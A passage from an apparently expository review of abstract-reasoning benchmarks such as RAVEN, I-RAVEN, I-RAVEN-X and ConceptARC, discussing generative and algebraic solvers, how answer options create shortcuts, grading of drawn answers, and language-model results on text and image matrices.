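Learned indifference to colour cannot be the whole explanation. Irrelevant attributes also vary freely in Hill and colleagues' items, yet PoNG scored 81% there on shape colour, which it had not trained on, with contrasting distractors and four options. PoNG can evidently transfer a relation to an unfamiliar attribute after some kinds of training. PGM differs from that dataset in its distractors, in the number of rules per item and in having rules that run down columns, and any of these could be responsible. A researcher with a PGM-like generator could test these differences by changing them one at a time. It would also be useful to add a few hundred items about shape colour to the training set. A network that had already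 learned progression as a general relation should then need far fewer examples than one that had to learn it again.

### Whether it is fair to expect an unseen rule

Barrett and colleagues do not think there is one correct way for a model to generalise, and they expect different regimes to matter to different researchers. The held-out triples regime is one of the easier tests to defend, because the network has trained on the relation and on the attribute and only has to combine them. A failure there is good evidence that it did not learn the relation in a general form.

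Li's test is more demanding because the training items contain no progressions. The test can be defended because each item has two complete rows that follow the rule, and Raven's test is meant to measure whether people can find a rule from such examples, but two rows are compatible with many rules, so a solver needs some reason to prefer a steady increase. People have seen steady increases all their lives, but a network trained only on constant values, sums and sets of three has had no reason to consider them. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of how well it learned the relations it did see.

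*Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* makes a similar point about its own comparison with people, whom it describes as "pre-trained" by life. In the study, 25 online participants did the same kind of task as the networks and were wrong 27.0% of the time. SCL, which had never trained on the rules in question, was wrong 26.8% of the time. SCL also tended to make more errors on the pairs of rules that people found harder and took longer over. The paper proposes testing people on relations they are unlikely to have met before, which would separate reasoning from experience. Neither PGM nor Raven's own items can do this.

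## Producing the missing panel instead of choosing it

A system that has to draw the missing panel has no answer options, so it cannot take a majority vote among them, as some networks apparently did on RAVEN. It will also rarely succeed by luck. A single central figure in RAVEN can have five shapes, six sizes and ten shades, so a random figure would be right once in 300 tries, compared with once in eight when choosing. Partial solutions also help less. On I-RAVEN, a solver that has worked out two of the three attributes has a 50% chance of choosing the right option, but only a 10% chance of drawing the right panel if it has to guess the shade.

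Removing the options also weakens some shortcuts in the grid. Copying the panel beside the gap gives a wrong answer if any attribute differs between that panel and the missing one, even where picking the most similar option would have worked. But a system could still learn a separate detector for each combination of rule and attribute, or recall rows from its training data. Li's transformer wrote out the missing panel as text and still did much worse on rules left out of training.

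### Drawings judged by other networks

Pekar, Benny and Wolf (2020), in *Generating Correct Answers for Progressive Matrices Intelligence Tests*, trained a network to draw the missing panels of PGM items. One part, an autoencoder, learns to compress a panel into 64 numbers and redraw it from them. Another part reads the eight context panels. It summarises the two complete rows as *r*₁ and *r*₂ and the two complete columns as *c*₁ and *c*₂, and computes

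*q* = (*r*₁ − *r*₂)² + (*c*₁ − *c*₂)².

Each summary is a list of numbers, so *q* records where the two rows differ and where the two columns differ. The network puts *q* in the gap in the third row and third column, then uses the result to produce 64 numbers, which the autoencoder turns into an image.

The generator never receives the options, but its training uses them. The researchers place the drawing in the gap and compute a summary of the completed row and column, then do the same with each of the eight options. Training moves the drawing's summary towards that of the correct option and away from those of the distractors. The parts that compute the summaries stay frozen during this step, because otherwise the network could reduce its error by changing how the summaries are computed instead of improving the drawing. Another network learns to tell drawings from real panels, which pushes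 the generator to make its drawings look real.

Pekar and colleagues graded the drawings with three networks already trained to choose answers. They gave each network a drawing and the item's seven distractors, and counted the drawing as correct if the network picked it.

| Panel shown with the seven distractors | Picked by WReN | Picked by LEN | Picked by MRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct panel | 76.9% | 79.6% | 93.3% |
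| Correct panel, redrawn with random variation | 58.4% | 62.3% | 76.5% |
| Generated panel | 58.7% | 60.1% | 65.4% |
| Random drawing | 22.3% | 29.6% | 21.5% |

WReN picked generated panels as often as redrawn correct ones, but MRNet, the most accurate judge, picked the generated panels 11 points less often. A weaker judge therefore makes the generator look better. The judges also picked random drawings unrelated to the grid more than one time in eight, so some of the generated panels they accepted were probably wrong.

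Pekar and colleagues also ran two studies with people. In the first, three highly trained participants each answered 30 items that contained the redrawn correct panel and 30 that contained a generated one. They picked the correct panel 72.2% of the time and the generated one 63.3% of the time, but this difference of 8 answers out of 90 could easily be chance. In the second, 22 untrained people checked only whether the attribute governed by the rule matched the correct answer. They accepted 70.1% of the generated panels but only 6.4% of panels picked at random from the options, so this check was much stricter than the judging networks.

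The generator also worked with unfamiliar values that fell between familiar ones. MRNet picked its drawings 61.7% of the time in PGM's interpolation regime, and 60.7% of the time on RAVEN-FAIR. But the generator's training depended on more than the correct answers. On ordinary PGM items, MRNet picked its drawings 65.4% of the time. That fell to 52.7% when the researchers left the distractors out of the comparison during training, and to 57.2% when they trained it without labels naming the rules.

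### An algebraic solver

*Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Xu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2023) presents a solver whose reasoning requires no training. Its only trained parts are four object detectors, which identify the position, type, colour and size of each figure. They were trained on 4,200 I-RAVEN images and have an average accuracy of 96.24%.

The solver treats each attribute value as a variable and each figure as a product of variables. A panel is then an ideal, the set of all polynomials that can be built from its figures by multiplying them by other polynomials and adding the results. Ideals can be broken into components, much as whole numbers can be broken into prime factors. For a panel with a black square and another with a black circle, the components are

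⟨*black* · *square*⟩ = ⟨*black*⟩ ∩ ⟨*square*⟩ and ⟨*black* · *circle*⟩ = ⟨*black*⟩ ∩ ⟨*circle*⟩.

Both contain ⟨*black*⟩, so the panels have the same colour. Four modules use such comparisons to look for patterns in a row, and they correspond closely to RAVEN's four rules.

| Module | Pattern it looks for | RAVEN rule |
|---|---|---|
| Intra-invariance | An attribute has the same values in every panel | Constant |
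| Inter-invariance | Different rows contain the same set of values | Distribution of three values |
| Compositional invariance | The values match after a shift of a fixed number of steps per panel | Progression |
| Binary operator | The first two numbers add or subtract to give the third | Arithmetic |

The solver keeps only the patterns that the first two rows share and uses them to compute the missing attributes. For example, if the shades are 2, 4 and 6 in the first row and 1, 3 and 5 in the second, only an increase of two fits both rows. If the third row begins with 3 and 5, the missing shade is therefore 7. When the shared patterns give conflicting values or no value, the solver picks a value at random.

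The same modules can choose among options by counting how many patterns all three rows would share with each option in place. The solver scored 93.2% on I-RAVEN and 92.9% on RAVEN this way. The near-identical scores are good evidence that it does not use the majority-vote shortcut that RAVEN allows.

When the solver generated answers instead, Xu and colleagues reported an average similarity to the correct panel of 67.7%. This is not the percentage of items solved. They pair figures that occupy the same position, give each pair the fraction of its four attributes that match, and calculate

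similarity = (sum of the pairs' scores) / (number of positions occupied in either panel).

Position is one of the four attributes, so a single central figure with the wrong type, size and colour still scores 25%. A correct panel can also score zero. If a rule requires two pentagons anywhere in a two-by-two grid, and the solver puts them in the bottom cells while the stored answer has them in the top cells, no figures share a position to be compared. The 67.7% score is therefore a poor measure of how often the generated answers obeyed the rules.

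### RAISE and its learned rules

*Towards Generative Abstract Reasoning* (Shi, Li and Xue, 2024) introduces RAISE (Rule Abstraction and Selection), a system that learns its rules. It converts each panel into eight short vectors, called latent concepts, which ideally each represent one attribute. For each concept, it arranges the vectors in a three-by-three grid with zeros in the gap, summarises the rows and columns, and selects one of four learned rules. It applies the rule to fill the gap, then draws the missing panel from the completed concepts. All the concepts share the same four rules, so a rule that RAISE learns from size can also apply to colour.

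Most earlier systems that generate answers used the answer options in training, which Shi and colleagues consider a risk because it could introduce shortcuts. RAISE trains by predicting hidden panels and doesn't need distractors, but it does use labels that specify which kind of rule each attribute follows. These labels cover 5% of the training items (300 of 6,000 per layout) in the four layouts without grids, 20% in the layout with a grid inside a large figure, and 100% in the other two grid layouts.

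To score RAISE, the researchers take the option closest to its predicted concepts as its answer. The next table includes PrAE and ALANS, two solvers from 2021 with hand-built systems for logical or algebraic reasoning.

| Solver | Items with rule labels | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE | 5% to 100%, by layout | 90.0% | 92.1% |
| PrAE | All | 80.0% | 85.7% |
| RAISE without labels | None | 54.5% | 67.7% |
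| ALANS | All | 54.3% | 62.8% |
| Transformer | None | 40.1% | 64.0% |
| Pekar and colleagues' network | All | 32.7% | 41.7% |

RAISE can also fill gaps anywhere in the matrix. When each panel held a single central figure, it identified one missing panel among eight candidates 99.1% of the time, and two missing panels 97.5% of the time. For two-by-two grids, the scores were 89.8% and 87.5%. The wrong candidates in these tests came from other matrices, which made them easier to rule out. With RAVEN's own wrong candidates and the gap in its usual position, RAISE scored 68.2% on two-by-two grids.

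In one example, Shi and colleagues replaced a correct white figure with a black one and had RAISE predict every panel from the others. The largest prediction error was in the replaced panel, in the concept that represents colour, so RAISE had evidently inferred what colour that panel should be.

Shi and colleagues also withheld some combinations of rule and attribute from training. In one test, which used single central figures, training included no items in which size stayed constant. In the other, it included no items in which the type, size or colour of an inner figure followed an arithmetic or distribution-of-three rule. They report that RAISE stayed relatively accurate on both tests, while CLAP, an earlier system of theirs, scored 19.5% and 8.6%. The result supports RAISE's use of shared rules, which were designed for this kind of transfer. It is weaker evidence that RAISE could handle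 a new kind of rule, because constancy, arithmetic and distributions of three all appeared in training with other attributes.

### Grading a drawing

A multiple-choice item has one correct option, but when the solver has to draw the missing panel, many drawings may be correct. *RAVEN* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, shows an item whose rule concerns only the number of figures, so their position, type, size and colour can vary freely.

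Comparing pixels penalises valid answers to such items. When Shi and colleagues matched RAISE's drawings to the options by pixels instead of concepts, its score on I-RAVEN fell from 92.1% to 77.8%, and on three-by-three grids from 78.7% to 39.5%. Pixel comparison is also a poor training objective, because it rewards a system for reproducing details that the grid does not determine. Even with a better measure, RAISE had trouble with such variation. When Shi and colleagues removed the random differences between figures in two-by-two grids, its I-RAVEN score rose from 71.3% to 97.9%.

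Near-exact image comparison can work if the rules determine everything in the panel. *TACIT Benchmark* (Medeiros, 2026) uses the same matrix items for drawing the missing panel and for choosing it from five options. A drawing passes if its structural similarity to the correct panel is at least 0.997, where 1 means identical. The drawing version is particularly useful here because each distractor differs from the correct panel in one attribute. If the four distractors change four different attributes, the correct value of each of those attributes appears in four of the five options, which recreates RAVEN's flaw.

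Matching a drawing to the nearest option allows for irrelevant differences, but it makes the score depend on the distractors again. The transformer in the table above scored 40.1% on RAVEN and 64.0% on I-RAVEN, although Shi and colleagues trained it only once and its predictions were the same for both. The two datasets have the same grids and differ only in their wrong options. Another system, LGPP, scored 6.4% on RAVEN, about half of chance, probably because a badly wrong prediction is usually closer to one of the distractors than to the correct panel.

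A program can avoid both problems by checking the rules directly. Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Diverse capability and scaling of diffusion and auto-regressive models*, represent each figure as three integers instead of an image. After a model fills in the last panel, their program checks whether any of 40 rules holds in all three rows. This check needs no answer options and accepts any panel that completes a shared rule. The best model, which generates one figure at a time as a language model generates words, succeeded on 62.4% of items. A diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines the whole matrix at once, succeeded on 45.2%. With a cruder method of filling gaps, the same trained diffusion model succeeded on 26.1%, so a low score can come from the way a model produces its answer rather than what it has learned.

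A generated row that follows the rules may still be memorised from the training data. When the first of these models generated whole matrices from scratch, 14.9% of its rows were exact copies of training rows, while the diffusion model copied none.

To grade images, a program would first have to read their attributes correctly, so some researchers use people or general-purpose AI models as judges. *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.949 between GPT-4o's grades and those of human experts. A judge's grades can correlate highly with experts' and still be too high, because adding the same number of points to every grade would not change the correlation. *GenPuzzle* (Zhao, Song and Wang, 2026) also measured the average difference from human scores. On its visual puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores were 2.8 points too high and Qwen3-VL's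 were 19 points too high. With Gemini as judge, the best of three image generators scored 30.9 out of 100 on completing visual patterns.

A grader may identify every shape in a drawn answer and still be unable to tell whether the answer is right. Xu and colleagues found I-RAVEN items in which two options were equally defensible. In one, the first two rows each contain a circle, a hexagon and a pentagon, in that order. The intended rule is a progression through the shapes, but the rows also fit a rule that each row contains the same three shapes. If the third row began with a hexagon and a pentagon, the progression would require a square, while the other rule would require a circle. A grader that checks only the intended rule would reject a reasonable answer, while one that accepts any shared pattern may credit answers the designer did not intend.

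### Rules supplied by the designers

Xu and colleagues wrote the algebraic solver's rules, so its 93.2% is not evidence of learned reasoning. They compare the solver to a gifted child who solves matrices without practice. But a child has to discover what kinds of pattern to look for, while the solver already has a module for each kind of rule in the dataset. Yang and Kunda consider that discovery part of what Raven's test measures, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their solver depends on prior knowledge.

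The result counts in favour of the items, because a program that applies the intended rules solves most of them. The grids therefore usually contain enough information to find the intended answer, and the tied options show which items need repair. The result is also a reason not to use the score alone as a measure of learning, since a system can reach 93.2% without having learned any relations.

RAISE learns more for itself, but its designers still helped it. They assumed that each attribute follows one rule, and they set the number of rules to four because the labels contain four kinds. The labels matter even more in training. With single central figures, RAISE scored 99.8% on I-RAVEN after training with just 300 labelled items, but 56.6% without any labels. The transformer scored 99.2% on the same layout without labels, so the items themselves contain enough information to learn from. Without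 labels, RAISE's accuracy also varied widely between layouts that use the same rules. On RAVEN it scored 87.0% when two figures stood one above the other and 47.9% when they stood side by side. Its learned concepts probably matched the real attributes much better in the first layout.

People also bring ideas of increase and addition to a matrix test, but nobody chose those ideas to fit the items. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by finalising a solver before testing it on kinds of rule its designers had not known about. The algebraic solver, for example, has no module for XOR. If some of its hand-written functions were replaced with trained ones, as Xu and colleagues suggest, a test with unfamiliar rules would measure how much the solver had learned.

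## Matrix items written as text for language models

The networks in the earlier sections were trained on thousands of items from the same generator as the test. A language model is trained to predict text, mostly from the web, so researchers can give it matrices without training it on them first. But if the model reads only text, someone has to describe the panels in words or symbols, and that person does part of the solving. The model's training text may also include discussions of the test, or even the items themselves.

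### Panels as lists of numbers

Researchers usually write each panel as a list of attribute values. In the I-RAVEN item shown earlier, (3, 5, 5) gives the type, size and colour of a single figure. The model still has to find the relation that each attribute's values follow and apply it to the last row. But it doesn't have to find the figure, distinguish its size from its shade or judge whether two greys match. It also doesn't have to work out which features correspond between panels, because each position in the list always describes the same attribute. The list omits features that RAVEN varies only as a distraction, such as the figure's orientation.

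Small changes in how an item is written can greatly affect a model's score. Camposampiero and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same I-RAVEN items in two formats. It got 93.2% right when each prompt contained the values of only one attribute, and 74.8% when the prompts contained whole panels. The rules were the same in both formats, but with the single-attribute prompts GPT-4 didn't have to separate the attributes itself.

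*Blackbird Language Matrices* (Merlo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) objects that transcribing pictures into text may give away part of the solution. Its own matrices are made of sentences. In one, the subject alternates between singular and plural while the number of phrases between the subject and the verb grows, and the model has to choose the sentence that continues the pattern. Because the grammar is part of the problem, the model has to find the relevant features itself.

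Removing perception has an advantage for testing relational reasoning, though. WReN may have failed on unfamiliar shades because it could not perceive them accurately, but if a model that reads the shades as numbers fails, poor perception cannot be the reason.

### Digit matrices and the dispute about them

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) made new matrices out of digits in brackets. Some items had one to three rules (constant, progression or distribution of three values), each tied to its own position in the bracket. Others had a single logical rule, such as XOR, applied to sets of digits. They gave the items to 40 students and to a late-2022 version of GPT-3, which received no instructions or worked examples.

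GPT-3 beat the students' average on every type of item, although the best student got everything right. GPT-3's odds of being right were 1.88 times the students' when it had to write the answer and 6.27 times the students' when it chose from options.

Webb and colleagues also found that the students' error rates were close to those of 80 people on Raven's Standard test, which suggests that the digit problems require much the same reasoning from people as the picture problems. They take GPT-3's success as evidence that it has the core abilities behind analogy, partly because people who do well on one kind of analogy tend to do well on others. Yang and Kunda reject this kind of inference from people to machines.

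The errors also give some reason for caution. GPT-3 and the students tended to find the same items hard (the correlation was 0.39), but the features that made items hard lowered GPT-3's odds of a right answer much more. In items with two rules, including a progression multiplied the students' odds by 0.41 and GPT-3's by 0.07. In the logic items, scrambling the order of the digits multiplied the students' odds by 0.52 and GPT-3's by 0.06. Perhaps GPT-3 relied on copying digits already in the grid, which is enough to complete a constant row or a distribution of three, while a progression may need a new digit.

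Two pairs of critics, Damian Hodel and Jevin West, and Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, argued that the models succeed on problems that resemble their training data. They tested another task from the same study, in which a model completes patterns of letters, but shuffled the alphabet. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse than with the normal alphabet. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the digit matrices were new, so GPT-3 could not have learned them from the web. They also attributed the failures to counting, because a solver has to work out each letter's place in the shuffled alphabet. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to find these places, it scored about as well as people, though on only 60 problems at each of two difficulty levels.

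The reply is persuasive about letters, because a model that cannot count may still see the analogy. But by the same reasoning, a high score on text matrices is little evidence that a model can solve matrices from pictures, since someone else has already done the perceiving.

Other researchers turned RAVEN itself into text. *In-Context Analogical Reasoning with Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) used GPT-3 and took answers from the probabilities the model assigned to text. Camposampiero and colleagues could not repeat this method because the version of GPT-3 it used is no longer available and its successors do not provide the necessary probabilities.

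Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*, tested RAVEN items with a single figure per panel, both with and without the answer options. GPT-4 scored 69.7% with the options and 41.0% without them. If it had known 41.0% of the answers and guessed the rest at random, it would have scored only 48.4% with the options, so guessing doesn't explain the whole gain. GPT-4 may have used partial solutions to rule out some options. Because these were RAVEN's original options, it may also have picked the one whose features were most common among them. Its score with options fell to 53.5% when symbols replaced the verbal descriptions.

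### Items that models may have read

RAVEN and I-RAVEN are online with their answers, and Camposampiero and colleagues warn that language models may have been trained on them. A model that has memorized an item can answer it without finding any rule.

Newly generated items prevent this, but a milder problem remains. A model may already have learned which patterns to look for, because papers and source code describe the four RAVEN rules. Yang and Kunda count working out which patterns to look for as part of what Raven's test measures.

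Researchers can look for signs that a model memorized answers by comparing its scores on published and new items. DeepSeek R1, a model from January 2025, scored 80.6% on I-RAVEN and 84.0% on new items with longer rows and ten times as many values. If it had been recalling I-RAVEN's answers, it should have scored higher there than on the new items. This comparison cannot show whether the model had already learned the rules.

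### Ten panels per row and a thousand values

Those new items come from I-RAVEN-X, which Camposampiero and colleagues created in 2025. Each item has three rows, with ten panels per row instead of three, and each attribute can have up to 1,000 values instead of ten. Each panel contains one figure with a type, a size and a colour. The rules are the same as in I-RAVEN, but the longer rows make arithmetic much harder because the last value in an addition row is the sum of the nine before it.

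In one item, with values up to about 100, the third row starts with (70, 35, 52) and (93, 34, 52) and ends with (6, 27, 52) before the gap. The first attribute takes the same ten values in every row, shifted one place each time, and the third row is missing 7. The second attribute falls by one at each step and the third is constant, so the answer is (7, 26, 52). The eight options combine these values with the alternatives 83, 55 and 37, as in I-RAVEN.

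The next table compares GPT-4 with R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini (set to high effort), two reasoning models trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. The I-RAVEN-X scores are for items with 1,000 values.

| Model | I-RAVEN, right option | I-RAVEN, arithmetic attributes | I-RAVEN-X, right option | I-RAVEN-X, arithmetic attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attribute per prompt (2024) | 93.2% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 8.4% |
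| GPT-4, whole panels (2024) | 74.8% | 27.2% | 74.0% | 1.1% |
| o3-mini, whole panels (January 2025) | 92.6% | 86.1% | 80.6% | 60.1% |
| R1, whole panels (January 2025) | 80.6% | 74.8% | 82.8% | 65.8% |

Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so these scores are best read as evidence about the test rather than about current AI.

### How the options hide a missing rule

When prompted with one attribute at a time, GPT-4 got only 8.4% of the arithmetic attributes right on I-RAVEN-X but still chose the right option on 76.6% of the items. This is possible because each attribute has only two values among the options, so a solver that knows the other two attributes has a 50% chance of guessing the third. Many items also contain no arithmetic, since the figure's type never follows an arithmetic rule and its size and colour each do so a quarter of the time.

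Suppose a solver handles every other rule perfectly and always guesses when it meets arithmetic. It gets the size right with probability

3/4 + (1/4 × 1/2) = 7/8,

and the same goes for the colour. It therefore finds the right option with probability (7/8)² = 49/64, or 76.6%. This is GPT-4's score. The exact match is partly luck, since the standard error with 500 items is about two percentage points, but a solver with no arithmetic at all could clearly score this high.

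The same reasoning changes the comparison between GPT-4 and the reasoning models. The reasoning models were given the options and replied with the number of one, so their accuracy on arithmetic attributes must have been calculated from the option they chose, and a guess would be right half the time. GPT-4 apparently wrote each value without being given the options, and a guess among 1,000 values would almost never be right.

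The scores fit this explanation. If a model chooses the right value for a fraction *a* of the arithmetic attributes and makes no other mistakes, it should find the right option with probability (3/4 + *a*/4)². o3-mini chose the right value for 60.1% of these attributes, for which the formula gives 81.0%, and its actual score was 80.6%. The formula comes within about one point in all six runs that Camposampiero and colleagues report for o3-mini without added noise. Almost all its errors on these items were therefore in the arithmetic.

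Correcting for guesses, as for PGM earlier, lowers the reasoning models' scores considerably. For o3-mini, 86.1% and 60.1% become 72% and 20%, and for R1, 74.8% and 65.8% become 50% and 32%. GPT-4's 73.6% and 8.4% need little correction. Camposampiero and colleagues emphasise that average arithmetic accuracy fell from 80.5% to 63.0% for the reasoning models but from 59.3% to 4.4% for the other language models. Much of that contrast seems to come from how they measured it. The reasoning models still look better when GPT-4 also receives whole panels, and R1 kept more of its arithmetic accuracy than any other model.

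A wrong sum doesn't prove that a model missed the rule, either, because it may have inferred that the rule was addition and then added nine numbers incorrectly. Webb and colleagues' experiment with code suggests a test. If a model gets the sums right when it can run code, it must have identified what to add.

I-RAVEN-X may have shortcuts of its own. To make an addition row, the program draws each of the nine values from zero up to whatever remains of the maximum of 1,000. If it draws uniformly, each value uses up half of the remainder on average, leaving only about 1,000/2⁹, or two, after nine draws. The last panel of every addition row would then be close to 1,000, which a solver could spot without adding anything. The low scores suggest that the models did not use this clue, or that the program works differently in practice.

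A wide range of values makes it easier to answer progressions correctly without working out the rule. Progressions rise or fall by only one or two steps, so copying the panel beside the gap gives almost the right value, while an alternative drawn at random from 1,000 values will usually be far away. In the item above, the correct option is the one most similar to (6, 27, 52). A solver could therefore do well on constants and progressions by choosing the closest option, and I-RAVEN-X's scores cannot rule this out for models that see the options.

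### Irrelevant attributes and blurred values

Camposampiero and colleagues made two further changes to I-RAVEN-X because a camera or an image-processing network does not deliver a clean list of relevant values. They added as many as ten attributes with random values, and they blurred the values of the other attributes. A blurred value is a list of three neighbouring numbers with probabilities, such as 853 with probability 0.02, 854 with 0.62 and 855 with 0.36. The true value always has a probability above one half.

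The next table shows results for o3-mini at medium effort on items with 1,000 values. The first figure in each pair is the share of items for which the model chose the right option, and the second is its accuracy on arithmetic attributes.

| Change to the items | o3-mini | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0%, 60.8% | 82.8%, 65.8% |
| One irrelevant attribute | 76.0%, 53.2% | 78.2%, 55.2% |
| Ten irrelevant attributes | 69.8%, 45.6% | 77.0%, 53.6% |
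| Strong blurring | 75.6%, 53.2% | 63.0%, 46.4% |
| Ten irrelevant attributes and strong blurring | 17.0%, 41.1% | 23.2%, 45.3% |

Adding a single irrelevant attribute reduced both models' arithmetic accuracy to little better than a coin toss. Their overall scores stayed near 76.6%, the score of a solver that guesses the arithmetic and gets everything else right. With both changes at full strength, the models also failed on the easy rules, and o3-mini's overall score came close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. Their arithmetic accuracy, at 41% to 45%, was no better than choosing an option at random, though it seems to have fallen less than their accuracy on the easy rules.

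This collapse is weak evidence that the models have not learned the relations. On clean items, o3-mini found almost every constant, progression and distribution rule, and the noisy items use the same rules. Camposampiero and colleagues suggest two other explanations: the prompts became too complex, or the models cannot keep track of several uncertain values at once. They lean towards the second and conclude that the models cannot effectively explore several possible outcomes together.

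But the items do not require that, because the true value is always the most likely one. A solver can keep the most likely number from each list, discard the rest and work on an ordinary item. The models either did not find this method or could not carry it out reliably over such a long prompt. A clean item has 37 panels, counting the options, and 111 numbers. With ten irrelevant attributes and blurring, it has more than 1,000 numbers, or nearly 2,900 if the irrelevant attributes are also blurred. People also lose track of intermediate results in matrix items, and few would manage thousands of numbers without paper.

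The token limit may also have lowered o3-mini's score. Its reasoning was limited to 25,000 tokens, and it averaged 18,482 on the hardest items, so it may have reached the limit on some of them. If a model gave no answer the program could read, the program recorded the first option. R1 averaged only 7,147 tokens, so the limit probably does not explain its low score.

A follow-up experiment could replace each blurred value with its most likely number before giving the item to the model. If accuracy recovered, that would mean the models could already infer the relations. A second version could keep the blurring but instruct the model to use the most likely value, which would test whether it had failed only for lack of that instruction.

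### The same items as photographs and as text

Newer models accept images, so researchers can directly compare the models' scores on pictures and text. For *VisRes Bench*, Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues (2025) built three-by-three grids from photographs. In a typical item, the number of objects rises along each row, and the model chooses one of four photographs to fill the gap. The researchers then wrote the same items as text, with entries such as "3 blue globes".

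GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 49.8% on photographs and 85.0% on text when the rule concerned a single attribute. When rules covered several attributes, it scored 66.0% on text and between 34% and 37% on photographs (the figure differs between parts of the paper). Guessing would give 25%. For the photographs, the researchers told GPT-5 which attribute to focus on and, where relevant, what kind of rule to look for.

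Malagurski Törtei and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is in turning images into symbols, not in reasoning. They also asked GPT-5 to read one attribute from a single picture. It was right 97.6% of the time for colour, 94.2% for the number of objects and 49.6% for the direction an object faced. At 94.2% accuracy per picture, GPT-5 would count the objects correctly in all twelve pictures of an item only 49% of the time (0.942¹²), which is close to its actual score of 50% on progressions in number.

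Perception cannot explain all of GPT-5's errors. It scored 52% when the three panels in each row had different numbers of objects, but 24% when two panels had the same number and the third differed, although both tasks required counting the same kinds of pictures. When it received the items as text, with no pictures to interpret, it still missed a third of those with several rules.

### NeuroCognition

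In March 2026, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh published the NeuroCognition benchmark in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* and tested ten models on it. It has 140 picture items from RAVEN and 200 new text items whose cells contain strings of characters. In one text item, the number of capital vowels increases down each column. A model either chooses from eight strings or writes its own, and a program accepts any string that follows the rules.

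| Model | Text, eight options | Text, free answer | Images, eight options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning off | 69.0% | 55.5% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.5% | 46.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning off | 56.0% | 38.5% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 56.0% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 48.5% | 57.0% | 49.3% |

Most models did much better on text than on pictures, though Qwen3-VL scored about the same on both. The gap does not measure perception alone, because the text and picture items have different rules, unlike those in VisRes Bench. People average 84.4% on RAVEN according to its makers, while Haznitrama and colleagues give 81.4%. Every model scored far below both figures.

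The picture items seem to have RAVEN's original options, so a model could have found most answers by taking a majority vote over the options' features. The models scored too low for any of them to have done so consistently. A language model given the items for the first time has not had thousands of answers from which to learn this shortcut, and it would also have to read the options correctly to count their features.

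The text options may have a similar flaw, because the program makes the wrong strings by altering the correct one. Grok 4 Fast got the highest text score in the table, 69.0%, with its reasoning switched off. An answer-only test would be worth running, although this score is not evidence that the model compared the options.

Three of the six models in the table did better when they had to write the answer than when they chose from options, even though a random string would almost never be right. With 200 items and a single run, gaps of a few points could be due to chance, but Qwen3-VL's 8.5-point gap is harder to attribute to chance. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Any written string that follows the rules is correct, so a model that imitates the nearby strings may satisfy a rule it has not identified. When a model chooses from options, a wrong string may fit some other pattern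 it has inferred. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, inferred a progression in string length when the rule concerned character types.

Haznitrama and colleagues later gave 15 items of each kind to nine people, who scored about the same on average with and without options. None came close to a perfect score, so the text items are hard for people too. The researchers also gave the models a list of the kinds of pattern to look for, but the list made no significant difference. They infer that the models' difficulty is with the reasoning itself and not a lack of information about which patterns to consider. The list may also have made little difference because the models had already learned the usual patterns in training.

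Correct answers can also come with poor explanations. *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?* (Sule, Ince and colleagues, November 2026) reported that Qwen3-VL-Flash correctly answered 89% of a set of simpler visual puzzles, and that another model rated Qwen's reasoning 50 out of 100 for consistency. The instructions appear to have included the correct answers, so the 89% does not measure solving ability. The rating still suggests that even a model given the answer may fail to explain it.

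In people, matrix scores correlate with scores on other tests of reasoning. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models and found almost no correlation (0.09) between scores on the picture items and average scores on eleven standard AI benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion. But if the result holds for more models, a model's score on picture matrices would be a poor predictor of how well it reasons elsewhere, perhaps because the score mostly measures how well the model perceives images.

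## Asking models to state the rule: the ConceptARC study

A correct answer rarely shows which rule a solver used, so some researchers also ask for the rule in words. Beger, Yi and colleagues did this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025, revised October 2026), using puzzles in which coloured grids change according to a hidden rule. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 read the puzzles as text, it got at least as many right as people did, but more of its correct answers than of theirs came with rules that the puzzles' designers had not intended. When it received the puzzles as images, it got few right but often stated the intended rule anyway.

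### Grid puzzles and matrices

The puzzles follow the format of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle usually has two to four demonstrations, each pairing an input grid with an output grid. The solver has to find the rule that turns each input into its output, apply it to a new test input, and build the resulting grid cell by cell. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. An answer is correct only if every cell matches.

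The demonstrations work like the two complete rows of a matrix, and the test input works like the incomplete row. But an ARC puzzle has no answer options to compare and no fixed list of attributes and rules. One rule might be to extend a line diagonally from an object to the edge of the grid, and the solver has to decide what counts as an object before looking for such a rule. People also wrote the original puzzles by hand, so a network can't learn a generator's regularities from thousands of items.

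Asking for the rule would work for matrices too, because in both kinds of puzzle several rules can fit the examples and give the same answer. Grading the stated rules would be easier for generated matrices, since the generator records the rules it used.

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduces ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles organised around 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, counting, and same and different. Each concept has ten puzzles, each with three test inputs, which makes 480 tasks if each test input counts separately. In one puzzle about sameness, only objects with the same shape remain in the output. In another, a line divides the grid in two, and the output contains both halves if they are identical but only the left half if they differ. The designers kept the puzzles easy for people, and they varied the puzzles within each concept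 widely so that a shortcut would be unlikely to work on most of them.

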